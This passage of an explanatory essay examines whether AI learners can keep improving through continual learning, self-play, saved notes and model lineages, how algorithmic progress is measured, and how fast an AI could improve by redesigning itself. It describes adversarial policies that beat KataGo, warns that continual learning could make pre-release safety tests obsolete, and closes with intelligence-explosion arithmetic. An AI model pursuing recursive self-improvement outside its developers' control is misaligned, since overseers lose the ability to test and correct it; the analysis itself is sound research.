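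Cursor, which makes programming tools, has gone further and retrained its Composer model on users' sessions as often as every five hours. But by early December, no leading laboratory had disclosed releasing a general model whose weights change as people use it. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes continual learning as "arriving in pieces" and says a deployed system is often no better after 500 days than on its first day.

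Douglas's forecast looks wrong if "solved" means that a model keeps learning a job for months as an employee does. It looks better if useful learning from practice is enough, since the newest models from Google and Anthropic improved over ten games in Epoch AI's test. The lack of a product is also weaker evidence against the forecast than it seems, because a company might have a working method and hold it back. Users could teach the model to be abusive, or safety tests done before release might no longer apply.

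### Which faults would come back?

Some of these remedies change the learning machinery, and others only change how people use it.

| Remedy | What it changes | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The mixture of training data | Setting |
| Stronger weight decay | One number in the update rule | Setting |
| Continual backpropagation | The update rule, by one extra step | Small redesign |
| Self-distillation | The training signal | Redesign |
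| Doc-to-LoRA | What writes the weights | Redesign |
| HOPE | The memory design and the update rule | Redesign |

Developers have to make each redesign only once, and the system can then use it for every subject it studies. So knowing how many redesigns AI still needs doesn't help us much in judging whether a human-level learner would need any.

People must largely fix catastrophic forgetting before they can build a human-level learner. A system that forgets one profession while learning the next can't learn jobs as well as a person, so it doesn't meet the definition. Neither does a system that needs far more practice than people do. Patel made this point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), taking the enormous effort that laboratories put into designing training tasks as a sign that their models still lack the core of human learning. Any new architectures needed to fix these faults,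 however many, are part of reaching human level.

Loss of plasticity could return after an AI reaches human level. A human career lasts about forty years, so an AI might match people over any period we could compare, then begin to stall after two hundred years' worth of experience. A very fast AI could accumulate that much experience within months. The known remedies might prevent this, but claims that they work indefinitely have so far rested on tests of a few thousand small tasks. More parameters would postpone the stall, with each doubling of size slightly less than doubling the time before it begins.

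Even then, the owner might not need new code. In the experiment with a hundred kinds of object, the networks that overtook the ageing one had the same design and training code, and differed only in starting from new random weights. An owner whose AI had lost plasticity could therefore train a new one on everything the old one had learned and written down. Progress would continue only if the new AI reached the old one's level with enough plasticity left to go beyond it.

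## Has any AI system kept improving by accumulating content?

Several AI systems have become much more capable without any change to how they learn. So far, each has either levelled off or been redesigned before anyone could see how much further it would have improved under the old design. The best evidence comes from programs that play board games against themselves. Researchers have also tested generations of learners that watch their predecessors, agents that keep notes, and language models that help train their successors.

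### Programs that play against themselves

AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go without studying human games, made use of a few peculiarities of Go, such as the fact that rotating the board changes nothing. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed these and applied the resulting program, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and a network with random weights, then repeats four steps:

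1. The network takes a position as input. It outputs a probability for each possible move, p, and a prediction of the result, v, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
2. A search program follows hundreds of likely continuations and uses the network to judge the positions it reaches. This produces a new set of move probabilities, π, which favours the moves that turned out best.
3. AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the actual result, z.
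4. The training code adjusts the weights to bring v closer to z and p closer to π. The next games use the new weights.

Training therefore reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where θ stands for all the weights and the last term keeps them from growing too large.

The loop works because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network would pick without searching. Training teaches the network to pick those moves directly, so the next search starts from better first guesses.

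AlphaZero overtook the leading shogi program, Elmo, in less than two hours of training and the chess program Stockfish in four. In a hundred games against Stockfish, it won 28 and lost none. After eight hours, it was stronger at Go than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It needed about 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games at this speed. The network design, the update rule and almost all the settings were the same for all three games, and only the weights changed as it learned. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so no single learner built up knowledge of all three. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

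Board games suit this loop unusually well. The rules determine exactly what follows from each move, so AlphaZero can try anything without risk or delay. They also determine who has won, so training never rewards a loss by mistake. A chemist has neither advantage, and a program that practised chemistry in a faulty simulation would learn the faults too. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his colleague Khurram Javed think the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a learner has to keep correcting its understanding of the world. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their objection applies to practising in a simulation, but a learner with fixed code could also practise in the real world.

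Even in a board game, improvement through self-play slows down. In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, a 2021 forum thread, a Go player suggested that this happens because the network is too small to copy the searching player exactly. If search adds 400 points on the Elo rating scale, enough to score about 91 per cent against the network alone, but the trained network falls 400 points short of the searching player, then it is no stronger than before. If this conjecture is right, a bigger network or a longer search could restart the improvement, and both are matters of scale.

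### What redesign added to KataGo

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source program that uses a modified version of AlphaZero's training loop. KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. To see why it needed less computation, Wu removed one change at a time and measured how much more training KataGo needed to reach the same strength.

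| Change | Training needed without it |
|---|---|
| Search deeply on only a quarter of moves, to finish more games | 1.37 times as much |
| Try unusual moves, but don't teach the network to copy the bad ones | 1.25 |
| Give distant parts of the network information about the whole board | 1.60 |
| Predict the opponent's reply as well | 1.30 |
| Predict the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 |
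| Add some inputs and shortcuts specific to Go | 1.55 |

Together these come to a factor of about 9. Wu thought this was an underestimate because the tests lasted only two days and some of the changes were still becoming more useful.

Predicting who will own each point on the board is a good example of how a better training signal helps. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't indicate where the mistake was. A network that also predicts ownership gets a large correction in that corner and hardly any elsewhere, so it can learn the same thing from fewer games.

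These are all changes to learning machinery, and they made learning much more efficient. They were not necessary for reaching a superhuman level, because AlphaZero had reached it without them.

KataGo's later history doesn't show how far one fixed version would have improved, because its training methods and network design kept changing. According to KataGo's project page, a five-month run that ended in June 2020 surpassed the earlier 19-day run within two weeks because of further changes in training. It finished more than 700 Elo points ahead, enough to score about 98 per cent against the old version. Volunteers then continued from that point to see how much further it could improve, and they have contributed more than 59 million games. In July 2026 the project released the first version of KataGo to support transformer models, described these models as stronger and more efficient than all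 its earlier ones, and announced that the main run would switch to them.

### What self-play didn't teach

KataGo also had a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker used less than 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level. Yet amateurs could beat the attacker. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it lost 72 per cent of the time. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several Go programs without a computer's help.

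Self-play may not remove such weaknesses, because a real program practises only in the positions that its own style of play produces, and it may almost never produce a dangerous ring. A program that can beat itself with a trick should learn to stop it, and idealised forms of self-play do lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three remedies.

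| Remedy | What happened |
|---|---|
| Practice games that start from positions with such rings | The original attacker stopped winning, but after more training it won 92 per cent |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute, won 81 per cent |
| A transformer instead of a convolutional network | Ring attacks still worked |

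KataGo learned to answer each attack it had practised against, so it could acquire the missing content in some form. But it didn't learn the general idea, which a beginner can understand after a short explanation. The transformer failed too, so the network's inductive bias probably isn't the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. They think a robust Go program will probably need significant design changes.

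*When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports another weakness, in programs that had learned poker and other small games through self-play. When an adversary took away carefully chosen options, the programs didn't recover no matter how much longer they trained. This is weaker evidence of a fault in learning, because losing its best move may leave a player worse off however well it learns.

The Go programs show that a fixed algorithm can far surpass people in one field and still miss something simple that doesn't come up in its own practice. A human-level learner wouldn't have to depend on self-play alone, because it could read about the ring attack or ask someone who had just lost to it.

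### Generations of learners

People get different experience partly because new generations replace old ones. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether artificial learners also benefit from this, using three small tasks: predicting a hidden sequence of digits, visiting goals in the right order on a seven-by-seven grid, and finding a short route between cities without seeing all their locations.

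In one version, each generation starts with random weights and trains alongside the best member of the previous generation, whose weights no longer change. The new learner gets no reward for imitating the older one but can watch it, all the time at first and not at all by the end. For comparison, Cook and colleagues trained a single learner for as long as several generations combined.

On the digit task, one handover was enough to beat a single learner that had trained for as long as five generations combined. The city task took two handovers, and later generations improved much less. On the grid task, the generations also beat a single learner with the same total experience. The single learners had settled too early on habits that worked fairly well, a problem known as primacy bias. Resetting part of a network to new random weights during training also helped, and combining this with generations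 helped more than either alone.

In the other version, the weights stay fixed and each generation starts with a fresh memory. Cook and colleagues first trained a network alongside a demonstrator that knew the answers but sometimes made mistakes. They then froze the weights, removed the demonstrator and gave the network new puzzles. Each generation watched the best member of the previous one, gradually lost sight of it, and finished alone. On the digits, later generations became better than the demonstrator. This worked less well if the demonstrator had been too accurate, because the network then relied on copying and explored too little, or if it had been too unreliable to be worth watching.

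These experiments are good evidence that passing content on to new learners can achieve more than giving one learner a longer life, with the same code and the same total experience. But the tasks had a maximum score, so the gains had to end. Cook and colleagues also used the scores to choose which learner the next generation would watch.

Studies of language-model agents have produced more mixed results. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game in which any gift is worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver. The richest agents survived each generation, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Groups based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and richer over the generations, while groups based on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. Claude's results also varied a good deal between runs.

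In the same year, Jérémy Perez and colleagues passed texts along chains of models, as in the game of telephone. The texts changed along the way, but nothing made them better. They tended to drift towards the models' own biases, for instance by becoming less offensive, and they drifted more when the instructions were looser.

### Notes and skills

An agent can also accumulate content in files by itself while its weights stay fixed. Voyager, a 2023 agent based on GPT-4, played Minecraft by writing short programs for tasks such as making a pickaxe. It kept the programs that worked and used them to build later ones. In 160 rounds it found 63 kinds of item, about three times as many as earlier agents. Its progress levelled off without the library of saved programs, and it found 73 per cent fewer items without the step that checked whether a task had succeeded.

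Notes can produce very large gains when there is a reusable trick to find. In 2025 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave models a "cheatsheet" that they could revise after each problem. In one set of problems, the task was to make 24 from four given numbers. GPT-4o solved about 10 per cent of these without notes and 99 per cent once it had written down a short program that tries every combination, which left it almost no room to improve further. Smaller models benefited much less, partly because they had fewer correct solutions to write down.

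An agent can also ruin its own notes. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that one agent, which rewrote its notes in full after each step, had an accuracy of 66.7 per cent when the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens. At the next step it condensed them to 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, lower than the 63.7 per cent it achieved with no notes. The researchers prevented this by having the agent make small edits to separate entries, which is a small redesign of its memory. Zidi Xiong and colleagues found in the same year that when a new problem resembles an old one, agents tend to copy the stored answer even if it is wrong, and that they do better if they store only answers that have passed a check.

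Whether a model benefits from notes also depends on how well it uses them. In Epoch AI's card game, for example, only the newest models improved with practice, although the earlier ones could take notes too.

KataGo has an unusually long-lived set of notes, a book of openings for the nine-by-nine board that stores the results of long searches outside the network. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that the latest edition is more than twice as large as the first. Most openings rated as draws in earlier editions are still rated as draws, but the evaluations of some other moves have changed a great deal. The network that generated the book had a few months of extra training on nine-by-nine positions, and KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns that it will have lost its ability to evaluate boards of other sizes. The book doesn't have this problem because adding new entries doesn't erase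 old ones.

However, an agent can keep only a limited amount of notes in view at all times. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay optimistic about written memory, imagines a model that can read a million tokens at once and needs half of that for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes about each, the other half fills up in 50 days. The model could write less, or move details into files that it opens only when necessary. The essay also expects a new model to arrive by then, inherit the notes and condense them. It accepts that notes supply information and that any gain in general intelligence has to come from the next model.

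### Models that teach their successors

Developers already use the output of one model to train another. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model with 32 billion parameters scored 47 per cent on a mathematics competition after practising by itself. The same model scored 73 per cent when it instead studied solutions written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. Stockfish, a chess program that lost to AlphaZero in 2017, now trains its networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its latest version also has a new network architecture, so its improvement isn't due only to better training data. A series of models, each trained on the output of the last, can keep improving only if students surpass their teachers. The DeepSeek model learned from a stronger one, but Stockfish was already beating Lc0 in major tournaments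 when it began to use Lc0's evaluations, so a program can also learn from a weaker teacher.

In 2026 a reader of an interview with Byrnes argued that such lineages could keep improving as humanity did. Each human generation learned what it could and gave the next a better start, the reader pointed out, though no individual learned continually for thousands of years. Similarly, a million copies of one Claude model could each gather a week's experience, and their developer could train the next model on all of it.

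Byrnes replied that training a new model in this way is much the same as fine-tuning the old one, and that neither would work for long. Training a model on everything it wrote would not make it smarter. Training it only on its final conclusions might help a little, but some conclusions would be wrong. The next model would confidently believe the wrong ones and make more mistakes as a result, so the models would get worse over time.

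Other readers answered that this happens only when nobody checks the output. One compared using unchecked output to giving a schoolchild the raw laboratory notebooks of a million graduate students. Scientists instead turn notebooks into papers, papers into reviews, and reviews into textbooks, removing many errors along the way.

Byrnes is right about unchecked output. A model is already the best possible predictor of its own writing, so training on an unlimited sample of it would change nothing. Developers often sample in a way that favours the more likely words, and then training makes the model more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the sampling squares the odds each time. After three rounds of training on its own answers, the first answer's probability is 96%, whether or not it is right.

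Limited samples can also make models lose rare words. If a word makes up one in a thousand of a model's words, a sample of 1,000 words has a 37 per cent chance of leaving it out. A new model trained only on that sample would never use the word, and neither would its successors. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that this kind of loss can lead to what they called *model collapse*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original text in every round.

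Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that it is enough to keep all the old data and add to it. In a simple case, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they could calculate the average error after n rounds as a multiple of the error in the first:

- n, if each round's data replace the last;
- 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if the data accumulate.

After a hundred rounds, the error is 100 times as large if the earlier data is discarded and 1.6 times as large if it is kept. Keeping the data prevents collapse, but the later models are still slightly worse than the first. To get better, they need information from outside, such as the result of an experiment or a check on their answers.

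How much a check helps depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. If it accepts a fraction a of the right answers and a fraction b of the wrong ones, then

odds of a right answer after the check = (a/b) × odds before.

Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of a certain type of problem right, and a checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Half of the accepted answers are then right. If a second model learns from these answers to be right half the time, and its own answers are checked in the same way, 90 per cent of those accepted are right. Repeating the process with a third model raises the figure to almost 99 per cent. A mediocre checker can therefore produce steady improvement, as long as it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones and the model sometimes finds the right answer. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that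 imperfect checkers could prevent model collapse in mathematical problems about matrices and in summaries of news articles.

If the checker accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones, then by the same arithmetic the right answers gradually disappear. Byrnes predicts such locked-in errors, and they are most likely where a model has to judge its own work. A computer can reject a faulty mathematical proof, but in Epoch AI's research tasks, models preferred their own output to better work by people, so a lineage that relied on their judgement could easily get worse.

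Byrnes objects that human mathematicians built up their subject without any such program to check them. But they could be corrected by other mathematicians, students who asked awkward questions, and engineers who used the results. They all had brains of the same design, so learners of one kind can evidently correct each other well enough to make progress. People can also repeat an error for centuries. European doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years, each generation having learned it from the last. The practice began to lose support in the nineteenth century, after the French physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled early with those bled late and found that bleeding did far less good than his colleagues believed.

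## How much of AI's progress has come from better learning machinery?

Developers have redesigned language models many times. Researchers estimate how much the changes helped by comparing older and newer models, usually on how much computing each took to reach the same level of performance.

Suppose a model took 10^24 arithmetic operations to train in 2023, and the number needed to match it falls sixfold every year. By 2026, training an equally good model would take about 4.6 × 10^21 operations, or 216 (6 × 6 × 6) times fewer. A developer who still used 10^24 operations in 2026 would get a model that would have needed 216 times as many with 2023 methods.

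Sixfold a year is the central estimate that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Single tests are of little use for such comparisons, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty on the same scale. They then related capability to F, the number of operations used in training:

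C = k · ln F + b.

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, each containing models of different sizes trained in the same way. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Better methods alone would have raised capability by about 0.3 a year, a little over half of the actual rise of 0.55.

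The estimate is very uncertain because k is. One Llama family implies a 4-fold yearly gain and another a 20-fold gain, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a different method, measuring how little compute later models need to match a level that others have already reached, and gets 16 to 60 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of 10, but also gives a reason to be suspicious of such numbers. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient, yet both models are transformers and their algorithms don't look that different.

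### An improvement that grows with scale

Before 2017 many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads one word at a time and has to fit whatever it remembers into a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at the earlier words through attention. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both designs at several sizes to find out what the switch was worth. For each design they fitted

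loss − 1.9 = a / C^s,

where the loss measures how badly a model predicts text, C is now the computing used in training, and a and s depend on the design. The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain however much computing a model used. If s is larger, the loss falls faster as computing grows. Setting the two designs' losses equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to

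C^(1 − s_LSTM / s_transformer),

where C is the amount the LSTM uses. If the LSTM's s were 70 per cent of the transformer's, for example, the advantage would double with every tenfold increase in computing.

The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the target loss fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the computing budgets typical of 2017, the factor was about 77. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the budgets of 2023 and added the other improvements they had tested or found in the literature.

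| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The gains multiply to roughly 3,400, and the shares use a logarithmic scale, so two successive tenfold gains count equally. On this account, one redesign produced nearly three-quarters of the progress, and much of its value appeared only as companies trained bigger models. The second row is hardly a redesign, because developers could adopt it by changing two numbers. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional computing into larger models, and in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the amount of training data should grow as fast as model size.

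Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives an imaginary case in which the usual method misleads. Developers switch to the transformer in 2018, then only train larger ones until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at the 2025 scale, the usual method would show a tenfold gain from algorithms during years when nobody changed the algorithm. The measured gain depends just as much on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use *mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. The series becomes 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but shows no progress relative to ordinary transformers because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

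These figures come from very small networks. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and was trained with fewer than 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 depends on extending a curve more than 100,000-fold. A slightly different slope would change the estimate a great deal.

Scale also distorts a comparison less when the models are only a year apart. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. In his example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, it could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the old methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match this smaller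 model, the gain is 2.5 times, which is lower but still large. Davidson guesses that companies calculate their yearly gains the first way, and he has asked them to publish the figures needed for the second.

### Better data with the same code

The name "algorithmic progress" is also misleading because it includes improvements in data. In Ho and colleagues' equation, b covers everything about how a model was trained except the amount of computing. Cleaner text can improve what a model learns, but the model's learning machinery may be exactly the same, just as a student can learn faster from a better textbook without having a better brain.

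Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) is the most direct attempt to separate the effect of better learning machinery from that of better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published way of building and training a model and a published collection of text. They trained models on different combinations, such as the 2019 model on the 2025 text, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and newer models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, well below the 44 expected from multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined improvements to the code, so combining separately reported gains probably exaggerates total progress.

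Three features of this experiment favour data over learning machinery. It begins with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest redesign. Its models were small, and Patel and Han suspect that small models need carefully chosen text more than large ones do. The result also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, medical papers and parliamentary debates, did worse than the 2019 text, probably because little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

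Much of the improvement in data came from filtering. Some newer datasets are filtered with a small program that has learned to predict which web pages will improve a model. A human-level learner could write such a program, or learn which books are worth reading, without any change to its own code. It would then get some of the gain that Patel and Han measured.

Data can also come from a better model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that learned from the outputs of the larger BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the computing to train. Counting only DistilBERT's final training would suggest a more than thirtyfold gain in training efficiency, although most of that gain came from learning from BERT. Ho and colleagues left out such models for this reason and still found rapid progress.

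OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source project, now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with $73 of training, about 1/600 of the cost. Byrnes tried to account for the whole saving in this case, and suggests that it might break down as follows.

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 |
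| Code better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

This division is a guess that fits the total, and others would fit it too. It agrees with his reading of the wider evidence that, since 2018, changes to the core learning algorithm other than the transformer have improved training efficiency less than tenfold, or by about 30 per cent a year. He leaves out the changes that let models handle very long inputs, because he couldn't find a way to measure them. He also argues that fitting code to hardware can't produce endless growth, since a chip can't be busy more than 100 per cent of the time.

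DeepSeek-V3 appears to show a larger gain from redesign, though part of the gain may come from its training data. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, its final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Epoch AI credits a more efficient form of attention, mixture of experts, and arithmetic with fewer digits. But the two companies also used different data, and nobody has trained DeepSeek's design on Meta's text to see how much of the elevenfold difference remains.

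### Reinforcement learning and the figures for 2026

Most of these estimates cover *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a large collection of text. Since late 2024, much progress has come from reinforcement learning done after pretraining. One reader of Byrnes's essay objected that he should have counted this as an efficiency gain, since a small model trained this way can match a much larger one that has only been pretrained.

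OpenAI's own figures support the objection. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The two models are 0.74 apart on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, whose equation implies that a developer relying on computing alone would have needed about 80 times as much to close that gap (e^(0.74/0.168) ≈ 82). Gundlach and colleagues cite a lower estimate, that the general shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining. Reasoning models also cost more to run because they write out long chains of reasoning.

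Rewarding a model for correct answers changes its training signal, so it is a redesign. The problems the model practises on are experience, and companies spend billions of dollars on these and other data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that reinforcement learning began to work well partly because pretrained models had become good enough to solve some problems. A model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. The benefit of the new training signal therefore depended on what earlier training had taught the models, and an experiment that tried to credit the whole gain to one or the other would give a different answer depending on which it added first.

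Anthropic's recent models show that companies can now achieve a lot without enormous training runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The largest models may have used more, since the figure applies only to most of the models.

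This is good evidence that something other than raw computing drove the improvement. It is weaker evidence for redesign, because a company that kept the same code and found much better data could report the same thing. Finding the improvements may also have taken a lot of computing. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers use a lot of it on experiments that never become part of a released model.

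Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has also begun to fall about seven times as fast, from about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026 to 0.156 a year since. OpenAI measured this loss on text from its own codebase, so more or better training on code could account for some of the change. The curve alone doesn't show whether the cause was a new architecture, better data or a larger training run.

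### Would the gains continue above human level?

Even an exact figure for how much progress came from redesign would describe systems that were still worse learners than people. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better in recent years at learning from limited data, and thinks developers have mainly given them more varied and better data. If he is right, most of the measured progress has little to do with learning from limited data, which is the ability that defines a human-level learner.

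Some redesigns also fix faults that a human-level learner wouldn't have. An LSTM that has forgotten the beginning of a long document can't go back to it, a problem the transformer largely solved. A person who forgets the first chapter of a book can reread it. A human-level learner would already have some remedy like this, so it wouldn't need the redesign.

Byrnes takes the history of language models as some support for his forecast. He describes a disagreement over whether researchers who adopt a new approach soon get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware, or whether thousands of person-years of improvements are still to come. A gain of less than tenfold since the transformer fits the first view better. He calls this fairly weak evidence, and it concerns improvements within one approach. Researchers may also have been close to the limit of the LSTM when the transformer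 replaced it.

Nothing in these measurements suggests that redesign stops helping at human level. Humans are one kind of learner that evolution happened to produce, and the curves relating computing to performance have no known bend at that point. KataGo's developer made its training about nine times as efficient after Go programs had already surpassed every human player. Someone could presumably also find a better update rule or memory for a human-level learner.

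But these studies measure how much computing a redesign saves, and therefore only its effect on speed. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted the same 1.9 from the losses of both designs, so they assumed that an LSTM with enough computing would predict text as well as any transformer. If that is true, the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of several hundred but was not strictly necessary. If the LSTM's loss would instead level off at 2.2, no amount of computing would let it match the best transformers. Their networks were too small to settle this, because the losses would be similar under both possibilities until they got close to their limit.

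Redesign comes closest to being necessary when a learner can't be scaled up without it. Patel and Han think better models were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of computing usable. As networks grow, their updates can become so large that training fails, or they can run out of memory, and researchers have had to change the code to prevent these failures. An LSTM must also finish one word before it starts the next, so a developer can't make it read a document faster by dividing the words among thousands of chips. The owner of a human-level learner could run more copies of it without changing its code, but might need to make some of the same fixes before making its network a thousand times larger.

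## What would a human-level learner gain by redesigning itself?

Until recently, people made nearly all the improvements to AI's learning machinery. But a machine that could learn any subject could also learn AI research, and then look for ways to improve its own code. In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) notes that many people have since questioned this.

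Good's machine is far above human level from the start. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers added the step before it. He used "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any person, and argued as follows.

1. If people build a human-level AI, they will probably do it by an *extendible method*, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. They will therefore soon be able to extend the method.
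3. Extending it will produce AI+.

Having a child produces human intelligence, but the method isn't extendible, because parents can't improve it to get a far more intelligent child. Writing a program that learns is an extendible method, and Chalmers expected that developers could both improve the learning algorithm and let the program learn for longer. Only changing the algorithm is redesign, so his argument for AI+ (AI that exceeds human intelligence) would hold even if redesign were unnecessary.

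Whether redesigning itself would take the learner much further depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each increase led to a smaller one, the total gain would level off, as in Yudkowsky's example of an optimising compiler run on itself.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, put the question as a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014):

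rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

In Bostrom's ratio, the rate of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles while the difficulty triples, progress slows by a third. An AI that works on itself adds to the effort as it improves, but it also uses up the easy improvements. The ratio has no units, so economists have had to find measurable quantities.

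### When does self-improvement speed up?

Suppose that an AI company has a fixed number of computers and that AI does all its research. Let A be the efficiency of its software, meaning how much work the computers can do with it, and let R be all the research done so far. Assume that

A = R^r,

so that doubling R multiplies A by 2^r. Doubling A also lets the same computers do twice as much research per month. Progress then accelerates only if r is greater than 1, which means that each doubling of research input more than doubles efficiency.

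The table compares a case above this threshold with one below it, if the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | r = 2 | r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Research needed for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the last | 1.41 times as much | 4 times as much |
| Research done per month, compared with the last | 2 times as much | 2 times as much |
| Time taken, compared with the last | 0.71 times as long | 2 times as long |
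| Months for the first five doublings | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 |

With r = 2, efficiency rises 32-fold in less than three years. It would become infinite after about three years and five months, so the equation must stop being true before then. With r = 1/2, the same 32-fold rise takes 31 years, but it would take 341 years if the amount of research per month stayed constant, as it would with a fixed staff of people. Self-improvement can therefore be very valuable even when it keeps slowing down.

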